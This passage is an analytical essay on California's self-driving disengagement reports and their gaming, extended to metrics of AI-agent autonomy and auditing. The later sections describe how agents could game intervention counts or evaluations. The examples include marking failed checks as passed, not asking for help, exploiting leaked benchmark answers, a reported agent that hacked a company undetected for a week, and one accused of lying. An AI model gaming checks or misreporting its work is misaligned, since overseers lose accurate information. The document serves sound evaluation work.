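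Waymo was right to leave out routine exits, since the rule didn't cover them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some manufacturers also left out driver takeovers that the companies judged unnecessary. This is sensible too if the aim is to count necessary interventions. But the companies made these judgments themselves and didn't publish the takeovers they left out, so nobody else could check their decisions.

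In November 2017, someone in San Francisco wrote on Twitter that a test car called Pickle, operated by General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, had run a red light. According to Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*, Cruise said that the light had changed while Pickle was on the crosswalk, and that the driver took over to avoid blocking it. Cruise did not include the takeover among the four disengagements it reported for that month, explaining that there had been no immediate safety need and no system failure. That reading is defensible because, although a car standing on a crosswalk puts pedestrians at some risk, the driver may have had plenty of time to move it.

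A more serious allegation concerns the year before. Cruise reported six "qualifying disengagements" in nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco in November 2016, about one every 380 miles, and declined to explain what "qualifying" meant. According to Jalopnik, a person involved in the tests told the news site The Information that a single car normally had four or five safety-related disengagements every couple of hours, in several dozen miles. If "several dozen" means about 40, that is one every nine miles, around forty times the rate Cruise reported.

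Cruise also listed only disengagements from what it called "planned tests". It is unclear from Jalopnik's wording whether this was in the filing for 2016 or 2017. If Cruise counted the miles from all its driving but only some of the disengagements, its reported distance between disengagements was too high. Leaving out the miles from all other driving would have avoided this bias.

The word "failure" also had more than one meaning in these reports. General Motors reported that none of its 105 disengagements in 2017 resulted from a failure of the autonomous technology. The DMV then asked eight companies to clarify their reports, and Edelstein (2018) describes the replies in *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars’ Shortcomings*. GM's Cruise cars had planned a turn into a lane without enough space, failed to yield to another vehicle and braked too gently for a stop sign. This reply is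 consistent with GM's original report only if "failure" excludes bad driving by a car whose parts all work.

The chipmaker Nvidia counted routine disengagements made to start or finish a drive and Nissan didn't, according to an Automotive News report cited by Jalopnik. For 2017, Consumer Watchdog, a Californian non-profit group, lists 24 disengagements in 5,007 miles for Nissan, or one every 209 miles, and 105 in 505 miles for Nvidia, or one every 4.8 miles. The difference in counting could explain the whole gap only if all but two or three of Nvidia's disengagements were made to start or finish a drive.

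Nvidia's later procedure gave its drivers less discretion. According to *Developing IncidentUI* (2023), staff had to fill out a survey after every disengagement, and the car would not return to autonomous mode until they submitted it. A company that works this way still has to decide which disengagements to report, but it keeps a record of the ones it leaves out.

Tesla's reports show that zero disengagements can mean very little. In its first report, Tesla claimed no disengagements but gave no other data, so no rate could be calculated. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* records that Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles for 2016, or one every three miles. For 2017, Tesla reported no autonomous miles in California and explained that it was collecting data from customers' semi-autonomous cars in normal use. This was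 probably a correct answer, since the rule excluded driver assistance. For 2019, Tesla reported a single 12-mile drive around its headquarters with no disengagements. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the mean distance between disengagements is at least four miles.

These are all reporting choices, and most are known because the companies explained them. Proving manipulation would require showing that a company knew of a takeover that plainly met the definition and left it out. The anonymous account of Cruise's tests comes closest, but it is one person's description of what was normal, without logs, and "safety-related" may be broader than the legal wording. Pickle's takeover is documented in detail, but the wording left unclear whether it counted.

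### How the rate became a ranking

The DMV said repeatedly that the reports were not for comparing companies, but journalists used them that way because they had little other data. CleanTechnica's *Annual Autonomous Car Disengagement Report Shows Waymo & GM Leading The Pack* (2018) is typical of the headlines. The Robot Report wrote that Nissan "finished third" in 2017 and that Mercedes-Benz performed worst. The table lists nine of the twelve companies that drove in California that year.

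| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 |
| Cruise | 131,676 | 105 | 1,254 |
| Nissan | 5,007 | 24 | 209 |
| Zoox | 2,191 | 14 | 157 |
| Telenav | 1,697 | 58 | 29 |
| Nvidia | 505 | 105 | 4.8 |
| Valeo | 574 | 215 | 2.7 |
| Bosch | 1,454 | 598 | 2.4 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,088 | 842 | 1.3 |

The bottom of the table is the least informative part. Bigelow (2018), in *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, points out that Navigant Research had just ranked Bosch and Daimler, Mercedes-Benz's parent company, third in the race to bring autonomous cars to market. Bosch explained that its three cars in California tested systems with no near-term product in view, and that its engineers concentrated on unusual situations, which makes for a much worse disengagement rate.

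Pooling the companies' results is even more misleading. Together the twelve companies had 2,304 disengagements in 507,126 miles, or one every 220 miles. Consumer Watchdog took this figure as evidence that the technology was nowhere near ready. But Bosch and Mercedes-Benz had 62% of the disengagements while driving only 0.5% of the miles. Without them, the rate is one every 584 miles.

At the top, the rates improved quickly. The following figures for Waymo and Cruise are in miles per disengagement.

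| Year to November | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 | 35 or 54 |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,254 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | about 5,200 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |

For 2016, Consumer Watchdog lists 284 Cruise disengagements in 10,015 miles, or about 28.4 per 1,000 miles, while Electronic Design gives a rate of 18.51 per 1,000 miles. Cruise's first report may have covered more than a year, which might explain the difference. The 2020 figures are from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*.

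Waymo's lead over Cruise in 2019 could easily have been due to chance. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* reports that Waymo had 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles that year, or one per 13,200 miles on average. Even if disengagements followed a Poisson process, the 95% interval for that average would run from about 11,000 to 16,000 miles, which includes Cruise's 12,221.

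The companies helped make the rate a public score. In a post about its 2018 results, Waymo (2019) announced a 96% increase in the distance between disengagements and wrote that the lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling a wide variety of situations. The same post called disengagements in new territory "actually a good thing", because they reveal problems to fix. Both statements are reasonable, but together they let a company present even a rising rate as a good sign, by attributing it to testing in new territory.

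A low rate of disengagements didn't guarantee few crashes either. Cruise drove 26% of the autonomous miles that companies reported for 2017, but its cars were in 21 of the 27 crashes. In both September and October, it reported more crashes than disengagements, though these looked like two of its better months by disengagements alone. This doesn't prove that Cruise's drivers missed anything, and Cruise attributed the crashes at least partly to San Francisco's complex traffic.

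### What moved the rate besides the software

The simplest way to raise the average miles per disengagement is to drive on easier roads. Suppose a car needs its driver once every 500 miles in the city and once every 10,000 miles on the freeway. Over 10,000 city miles, it will have about 20 disengagements. Another 90,000 miles on the freeway will add about nine, raising the average from 500 miles to about 3,450 with no change to the software.

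Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* quotes an article in which Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in self-driving cars, described the incentive the reports created. To look good, he said, he would register in California and never test. To look even better, he would drive "a ton of easy freeway miles" there and do his real testing elsewhere. He did not accuse any company of doing this, and Cruise, for one, drove more than 125,000 of its 131,676 miles in 2017 within San Francisco.

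Much testing took place outside California. Waymo's mileage on the state's roads fell by 45% in 2017, to 352,545, while its national total reached nearly two million, so the public record covered less than a fifth of its driving. Ford moved its road tests to Detroit and Pittsburgh, and Uber moved to Arizona for a time after losing a dispute over whether it needed a California permit. Claims Journal reported in February 2020 that Arizona and Florida had become centres of testing partly because they didn't require disclosure. Companies also had other reasons to test elsewhere. Ford said it was testing closer to home, and Waymo was preparing a taxi service in Phoenix.

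An annual average can also hide changes within the year. Cruise averaged 1,254 miles per disengagement in its 2017 report, but the average was 395 miles in the first three months and 5,224 miles in the last three.

The number of disengagements may depend as much on the test driver's caution as on the road. DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* describes an analysis of the reports for 2014 to 2019, which found that drivers initiated more than 80% of disengagements because they felt uncomfortable or as a precaution. As companies gained experience, the system disengaged less often, while disengagements by drivers rose slightly. The researchers suggest that drivers had come to trust the technology less or understand its limits better.

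Suppose a company has 100 disengagements in 100,000 miles, 80 of them initiated by drivers. If it tells its drivers to wait a little longer and they take over half as often, the total drops to 60 and the average distance between disengagements rises from 1,000 miles to 1,667. Some of the 40 takeovers that disappear would have been unnecessary, but the rest of the improvement comes from the company letting its drivers miss necessary interventions on public roads.

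Drivers could also avoid a disengagement by never switching on the autonomous mode. Chris Urmson, head of the self-driving company Aurora and formerly of Google's project, told Claims Journal that measuring by disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because drivers feel under pressure and hesitate to engage the system. If a driver steers through a difficult junction by hand, the record includes neither those miles nor any disengagement the junction might have caused. In 2019, Aurora drove 13,429 of its 39,729 test miles autonomously. There can be good reasons to drive manually, such as collecting data, but the reports don't show which stretches drivers chose to leave out.

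### The companies' objections and the case for the reports

By early 2020, the two leaders, Cruise and Waymo, had turned against the measure. In January, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and technology chief, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he argued that drivers sometimes take over out of caution or as a courtesy to other road users, and that the reports pushed companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places. In February, a year after presenting its falling rate as progress, Waymo posted that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities and doesn't distinguish it from competitors.

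Safe Autonomy (2020), a blog on self-driving car safety, called the apparent reasoning behind the reports much too simplistic. That reasoning was that disengagements would fall as the technology matured, and that a company could remove the driver once there were none. The blog argued that the public should worry about how safe the road tests themselves were.

The objections to ranking companies are sound, and the DMV agreed with them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, by Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), treats the reports as a general example of what goes wrong when people use monitoring data to compare AI systems. They argue that a company can accurately record an event that doesn't measure the ability readers want to compare. They add that the developer usually holds the most complete records of exposure and failures, and has an interest in the result.

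That last point weakens the companies' case. They knew the roads, the speeds and the reason for each takeover, and could have published all of it. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. Vogt did propose that experts review large amounts of raw video instead. This would be more informative, but outsiders would depend on companies to supply the video.

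Consumer Watchdog had defended the reports since early 2017. Its privacy director, John Simpson, called them "the only way the public can find out" what companies were doing on public roads. Federal regulators at the time only invited voluntary safety assessments, and no other state required comparable numbers. In 2020, Claims Journal still described the reports as the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States. Federal rules added nationwide crash reports in 2021, but Lin and colleagues note that these don't include the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

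The reports were more useful for finding out why cars needed help than for ranking companies. Of Waymo's 110 disengagements in 2019, 61 involved perception, such as failing to detect an object correctly. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used the filings to classify the causes of disengagements. This kind of analysis doesn't require companies to use the same reporting threshold, but it can only cover the events they chose to describe.

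### Remote assistance

The count also omitted help that a car received while its autonomous mode stayed on. A remote assistant is a person in an operations centre who advises a driverless car, for example on how to get past a blocked lane. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) distinguishes assistants, who give guidance while the car stays in control, from remote drivers, who can steer and brake from a distance.

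Under the old rule, a remote operator could initiate a disengagement, but advice didn't count as one, however badly the car needed it, because advice doesn't deactivate anything. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* explains that a car without a safety driver could have only two kinds of disengagement: an order to stop from the operations centre, or a notice of software failure. The blog also reports that Cruise listed no disengagements in 6,400 miles without a safety driver, and considers this a good sign. It is, but the cars could have needed a lot of help or very little over those miles. If they had asked for advice every 50 miles, and would have stayed stuck without it a quarter of the time, they would have needed 32 interventions, or one every 200 miles, and the report would still have shown no disengagements.

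This gap grew as companies removed the safety drivers. In the year to November 2023, test cars covered a record 9,068,861 miles in California, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024). Driverless tests made up 36% of those miles. Once a company began commercial service under a deployment permit, its cars no longer appeared in the disengagement reports. The public could therefore see how often safety drivers had to take over, but not how often driverless cars needed help from remote staff.

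California's 2026 rules regulate remote staff more closely, but none of the measures that replaced disengagements counts requests for their advice. The DMV first proposed requiring a permit for every remote assistant. It dropped the proposal after the industry objected that assistants don't drive, though companies must still train them and keep records of their licences.

### Why California dropped the reports

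In February 2026, the California DMV released what appears to be the last set of disengagement reports, covering more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. On 28 April, it adopted new regulations that ended the requirement to file these reports. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the new rules.

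The DMV's April 2025 draft had kept disengagement reporting, and the industry opposed expanding it. The DMV changed course in a revised text published that December. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that stakeholders had asked for a measure of system failures instead, to avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". In its final statement, the DMV concluded that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

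Three new counts do most of the work of the old one.

| Event | Which cars | What companies report |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | Cars with a safety driver | The driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisation | Driverless cars | The car becomes immobilised, including when it puts itself in a safe state after a problem |
| Hard braking | Test cars of both kinds | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more |

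Companies must also report miles, crashes and the notices police issue when a car breaks traffic law. In the February release, the DMV said reports of miles, system failures and immobilisations would cover commercial deployment as well as testing, which closes one of the largest gaps in the old record.

Critics had complained for years that companies reported too few takeovers, and the DMV ended the reports because companies reported too many. Both complaints can be true. Nvidia counted the ends of drives, while Cruise left out Pickle's takeover, so as counts of necessary interventions, Nvidia's total was too high and Cruise's may have been too low. These errors don't cancel out, because they are in different companies' totals.

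The DMV's account of the old rule is harder to accept. Its final statement says the rule required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones. The regulation's text required them to report only deactivations that followed a detected failure or were necessary for safe operation. Waymo's filing for 2016 mentioned many thousands of deactivations but listed 124, which would have openly broken the law if the rule had covered every one. Over-reporting was therefore at least partly a result of unclear wording. The DMV could have clarified the wording instead, as Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive had suggested in 2020 when he said that policymakers should spell out when a driver should take control.

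### What the narrower definition gains and loses

The new definition removes a large source of noise. Takeovers to wave a pedestrian across or to park at the end of a shift no longer count, so a cautious driver raises the company's total less. Companies report monthly instead of annually, on a standard template with a dictionary of terms. They must also give the time and location of each system failure, with latitude and longitude to four decimal places, so an analyst can tell whether it happened on a freeway or a downtown street.

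The DMV describes the mileage reports as monthly totals under each type of permit and doesn't mention the kind of road. If the template asks for nothing more, an analyst will know where the failures happened but not how far the cars drove on each kind of road, and so won't be able to calculate separate rates for freeways and city streets.

Hard braking leaves companies less room for judgement because instruments measure it. But the 35 mph threshold excludes many city streets where robotaxis work. The DMV chose that threshold because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and because it didn't want to penalise cars for sensible stops. It also dropped an earlier proposal to make companies explain what led to each event.

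Under the old rule, a company's main discretion was in deciding whether safety required the takeover. Now it is in deciding whether the driver was responding to a "failure", meaning a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. When Waymo clarified its 2017 report, it admitted that a car hadn't seen a sign against turning right on red, though all the equipment may have been working normally. One company could call this a software failure because the car didn't do its job, while another could call it a limitation of a system that was performing as designed. The new form's categories of cause include software issues and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the DMV wants a broad reading, but companies can still interpret "reliably" in different ways.

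Cruise's 2017 report shows how much could depend on this. It contained 105 disengagements, and General Motors attributed none of them to a failure of the technology. If the company had applied the same reading under the new definition, it would have reported zero system failures in the same 131,676 miles. By the usual calculation, that would support a claim of at least 44,000 miles between failures at 95% confidence, compared with the 1,254 miles between disengagements that it reported.

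Some necessary takeovers will be left out of the count even if every company is scrupulous. Google's simulations showed that a takeover can prevent a crash that another driver's recklessness would have caused, even when the car hasn't failed. The other counts can also miss these cases, because a test driver who steers away in time, before the car begins to brake, leaves no crash or hard braking to report.

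## Reporting a figure that is hard to game

Carmakers in California could choose which takeovers to report, but they had to report every mile their test cars drove in autonomous mode. A company that announces how long its AI agent works alone can also choose the tasks, how to measure time, and which runs to include.

### Ways to raise the figure without improving the agent

| How the figure rises | What would expose it |
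|---|---|
| The agent guesses instead of asking | Missed interventions found in a random audit |
| Supervisors hold back | The same audit, plus the failure rate of finished work |
| The tasks get easier | The mean on a fixed set or fixed mix of tasks |
| The company excludes bad runs | The number of runs started and how each one ended |
| The company quotes its best run | The number of attempts and the survival curve for all of them |
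| The agent works more slowly | Tool calls, or hours of equivalent human work, per intervention |
| People give more help during set-up | Human minutes of preparation per task |
| People repair the work afterwards | Human minutes of review and repair per task |
| Another AI steps in instead of a person | The number of corrections and blocks by the other AI |

The figure can nearly double without anyone lying. Suppose an agent needs help every 10 hours. A new version takes 25% longer to do the same work, supervisors fail to make a fifth of the necessary interventions, and the company drops a few odd-looking runs that contain a fifth of the remaining interventions. The mean time between interventions rises to 10 × 1.25 / (0.8 × 0.8), or about 19.5 hours.

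Even the model's developer may not see the help people give after a run. Anthropic notes that an agent built by one of its customers may look autonomous in Anthropic's data even though a person reviews its work later. If a supervisor used to spend 30 minutes intervening during a run and an engineer now spends 40 minutes on repairs the next morning, the run has no interventions but takes 10 more minutes of human time.

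Replacing a human supervisor with a second AI saves human time, so a company can fairly publish a figure for the two systems together, but it shouldn't quote that figure for the first agent alone.

Product design can lengthen runs too. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) summarises a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode for Codex, its coding agent, in which the agent would keep working until the user put it to sleep and would create follow-up tasks for itself. An agent that picks its own tasks could work all night on easy ones, so hours on self-chosen work belong in a separate total.

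### Announcements of day-long runs

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported observing the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complex tasks. That sentence doesn't give the number of attempts, the number of interventions or the results. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, adds that the model built an entire application in 30 hours with "minimal oversight", which could mean no interventions or several.

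Two months later, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reported that the model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. OpenAI wrote that the model would fix test failures and "ultimately deliver a successful result", but didn't say how often it did so, how many runs there were or whether anyone helped. The Decoder also noted the lack of detail about the tasks. The announcement still advises developers to review the agent's work before deploying it, and the 24-hour figure doesn't include the time people spend on that review.

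The number of attempts matters most. If an agent has a constant hazard and needs help every 5 hours on average, about one run in 400 will last 30 hours without it. A company that tries 1,000 tasks of at least 30 hours each has a 92% chance of seeing at least one such run. Even if Anthropic's 30-hour run was the only attempt and nobody helped, the run would show only that the mean time between interventions is at least 10 hours, at 95% confidence.

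Bottleneck Labs, a small company, was much more open about the outcome of its run. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that had 24 hours, a Mac, $350 and a live iPhone app, with instructions to grow the business. The agent made 1,129 tool calls and spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It ended with $250.50, no new revenue and 66 users, up from 61. In its headline, the company accuses the agent of lying and spamming. The summary of results doesn't count interventions, but it shows that the agent ran for a day and achieved little. The company chose the length of the run, so the 24 hours aren't evidence of the agent's ability either.

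An even longer run was a security failure. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent that hacked the AI company Hugging Face had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. That is seven times as long as the run claimed for Codex-Max, and it lasted that long because nobody was in a position to step in.

The 46% success rate on research tasks that Udinmwen reported for OpenAI's agents is more useful than either record because it accounts for failures. An announcement of a long run could do the same in one sentence, such as "We started 50 runs on tasks of this size; 31 succeeded without help, 12 needed help after a median of nine hours, and 7 failed without anyone noticing."

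### Targeted training and leaked answers

A developer can also raise a score by training on the kinds of task the evaluator uses. *How to game the METR plot* makes this argument about METR's time horizon. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. The topics were public, and most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, so a developer could generate or buy training data on them. The post doesn't accuse any company of trying to improve its score this way, and notes that companies have other reasons to train on such work.

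With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can change the result a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but none of the six that take two to four hours. The post argues that those six failures helped lower the model's horizon to 59 minutes.

METR staff replied in the comments. One showed that horizons still grow exponentially with a different curve in place of the logistic one. Another, who had co-written the original paper, agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons to be careful with the results. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to reward-hack (get the score without doing the work).

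METR checks every evaluation for reward hacking. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR changes the scores where necessary. An agent could use reward hacking to lengthen its time between interventions, for instance by marking a failed check as passed so that the supervisor gets no alert. Evaluators should therefore review some of the runs with the longest times between interventions, as well as the failures.

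METR also warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. After its May 2026 update, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 still had no published horizon. METR's policy is to publish a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. That policy commits METR to publishing disappointing results, though METR still decides which estimates are sound and which models to test first. Companies could adopt the same rule for their own agents and list the versions they haven't measured.

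Agents can inflate a score even when no developer intends it. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three leaks, all since closed, in its tests on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Agents could open a file containing the answers, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents often went straight to websites that hosted copies of the answers.

### The incentive not to ask

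Anthropic encourages other developers to train models to recognise their own uncertainty and raise it with people. Pan and colleagues argue that when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and asks for human review, evaluators should count this as reliable behaviour. But training an agent to do this may shorten its time between interventions.

Suppose three agents each work for 100 hours on the same tasks and face the same 40 uncertain decisions. At 10 of these, the agent's best guess would be wrong and cause a failure, which a person would have to repair. Nothing else goes wrong, and a person takes five minutes to answer each question an agent asks.

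| | Always asks | Asks selectively | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 40 | 12 | 0 |
| Questions that prevented a failure | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Failures from wrong guesses | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Hours per question | 2.5 | 8.3 | No questions |
| Hours per necessary intervention, including missed ones | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Human minutes if a repair takes 30 minutes | 200 | 120 | 300 |
| Human minutes if a repair takes 3 hours | 200 | 420 | 1,800 |

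Counting all human acts makes the silent agent look best. Counting necessary interventions, including missed ones, gives all three agents the same mean of 10 hours, because each wrong guess counts once whether or not the agent asks about it. This removes the penalty for asking but doesn't reward it. The result also depends on auditors finding every missed intervention. If they find only half, the silent agent's mean rises to 20 hours, while the agent that always asks stays at 10.

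One remedy is to report useful questions separately, using two percentages. The first is the share of questions that prevented a failure, which is 25% for the agent that always asks and 67% for the selective one. The second is the share of wrong guesses that the agent asked about, which is 100%, 80% and 0% for the three agents. Asking more readily will usually raise the second percentage but lower the first, so a developer can't easily raise both without making the agent better at recognising its mistakes. A developer could still cheat by training the agent to record a bad guess before each question, which would make the question look useful. Evaluators can check for this by replaying some runs with questions switched off.

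The other remedy is to penalize the agent for wrongly staying silent, as in the last two rows of the table. This gives it a direct reason to ask, but the ranking depends on the size of the penalty. The selective agent saves 140 minutes of answering questions compared with the agent that always asks, but it causes two more failures, so it ranks higher only if each repair takes less than 70 minutes. A developer who sets the penalty can therefore choose which agent ranks first. The two percentages are better for public reports because they don't require a penalty. A company that knows what its own failures cost can add one when it chooses an agent.

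### Measures to publish with the mean

Whether an agent asks at the right moments depends on how well it can tell when it is likely to fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability and eleven other properties in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The study ran 165 GAIA tasks and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench five times each, and also tested the agents with reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberate tool faults.

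The twelve metrics belong to four groups. The table lists one metric from each group and the range of its scores in Princeton's tracker, where 1 is always the best score.

| Group | Example | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome when the agent repeats a task | 0.55–0.87 |
| Robustness | Accuracy with reworded instructions, relative to the original wording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Higher confidence on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
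| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |

The consistency score for a task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the metric has to appear next to the success rate. The tracker's least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for consistency, almost the same as an agent that solves 79.1%. Consistency is still useful to a supervisor. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, the supervisor can take those tasks away from it, but if it fails at random, someone has to watch everything.

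An agent that guessed would score 0.5 on predictability. The tracker's most accurate agent, which solves 80% of tasks, scores only 0.54. If it could ask for help on the ten tasks it felt least sure about, it would choose them hardly better than at random. But the researchers asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, and an agent might judge its uncertainty better or worse halfway through.

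Robustness shows whether the mean time between necessary interventions is likely to hold outside the test. A company could measure this mean under normal conditions and again with reworded instructions and tool faults, and publish both results.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, which has improved only slightly in 24 months while accuracy has risen steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The comparison with accuracy is a little unfair because some scores had little room to rise; most models already handled tool faults almost perfectly, for example. But predictability scores were low and did have room to rise.

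The researchers also doubt that a mean time between failures can yet describe AI agents. It requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, all of which they argue agents in general lack. This is a good objection to publishing one figure for a model in all its uses, but a weaker one when a company measures one agent doing one job, because it can specify all three and limit its claim to that job.

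### Adding severity

A mean counts a misnamed folder and a deleted database as one intervention each. Rabanser and colleagues give rule violations a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. They then calculate

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The overall score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. The weights have a similar problem, since the worst possible violation counts only four times as much as a minor one.

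Measuring severity in money avoids this limit. Suppose two agents each need 50 necessary interventions in 1,000 hours, so both average 20 hours between interventions. Without intervention, each of A's errors would have cost $100, while 49 of B's would have cost $20 each and one would have cost $50,000. The expected loss without supervision is $5 an hour for A and $51 for B. B's figure is very uncertain because nearly all of it comes from one event, so the company should publish the number of errors in each severity class as well as the average.

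### A one-page reliability case

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy. It sets out the system's intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, metrics, evidence, monitoring and limits. The version below adds the entries needed to detect the tricks in the first table. The agent and its numbers are invented.

| Heading | Entry |
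|---|---|
| Intended function | Match supplier invoices to orders and prepare payments |
| Operating conditions | One company's accounts, September to November; same model, prompt, tools and permissions throughout |
| Necessary intervention | A human act without which a payment would have been wrong, late or stuck |
| Exposure | 1,200 active hours; 96,000 tool calls; about 3,600 hours of equivalent human work |
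| Runs | 600 started: 530 finished, 40 reached the eight-hour limit, users abandoned 30 |
| Human acts | 100 answers to questions, 38 of them necessary; 50 interruptions, 22 of them necessary |
| Missed interventions | 8 in a random 400 hours, or about 24 in total |
| **Mean time between necessary interventions** | **14 hours (95% interval about 11 to 19)** |
| Runs with no necessary intervention | 94% after one hour, 80% after four |
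| Wrong guesses | The agent asked about 38 of roughly 84, or 45% |
| Severity | One severe error, a duplicate $18,000 payment that a supervisor stopped; no severe errors among the 8 missed interventions |
| Other human time | 60 hours of set-up and 90 hours of review, plus 15 hours for the interventions |
| Help from other AI | A second model blocked 310 payments |
| Consistency | Same outcome in all five repeats for 36 of 50 tasks |
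| Robustness | 12 necessary interventions per 100 hours with tool faults, compared with 7 normally |
| Monitoring | Weekly counts of interventions and hours; monthly audit |
| Limits | No evidence beyond eight hours or for other companies; expires if the model, prompt, tools or permissions change |

Leaving out the missed interventions would make the agent look more autonomous by raising the mean to 20 hours, and counting only the interruptions would raise it to 24. But a higher mean would save this company little time. People spent 165 hours on the agent's work, only 15 of them on interventions, so doubling the mean would save about seven hours, and faster review would probably save more.

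The audit behind the severity entry found no severe errors in 400 hours, but at 95% confidence there could still be up to nine undetected ones in the full 1,200 hours. If one such error could bankrupt a supplier, the company needs to audit far more than a third of the hours before it lets the agent release payments itself.

### What outside auditors would need

An outsider could check the arithmetic on that page but not the inputs. To check those, auditors would need:

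- **A complete list of runs** from a source that the reporting team doesn't control, such as billing records. If the company paid for 400 million tokens and the reported runs used 300 million, a quarter of the usage is missing.
- **The counting rules**, with proof that the company fixed them before the period began.
- **Full records of runs that the auditors choose**, with saved files so that they can replay interventions. Pan and colleagues would have each log connect the task and the system's version to the tools used, the permissions checked, any human help, the effects outside the system and the severity of any failure.
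- **Staff records** that show who was able to step in during each hour, and how long people spent on set-up and review.
- **Results that the company didn't publish**, including earlier versions of the agent and tests that it stopped early.

Auditors can't verify everything themselves, so they also need written assurances. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on OpenAI's assurances that no known evidence directly contradicted METR's main results, and that OpenAI had shared any techniques known to improve the model's performance drastically. A company that publishes a time between interventions could similarly state that it knows of no excluded runs or unrecorded help that would change the figure much. If that statement were false, it would be easier to challenge than a vague announcement.

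Anthropic can't reliably group its customers' requests into sessions, so auditors of an agent built by a customer would have to get the logs from that customer. Those logs may contain private data. Pan and colleagues accept that companies will need to protect this data, as long as an auditor can still reconstruct what happened.

Publishing the formulas also helps. Four outside readers independently told the Princeton team about a mistake in its original consistency metric, which gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree.
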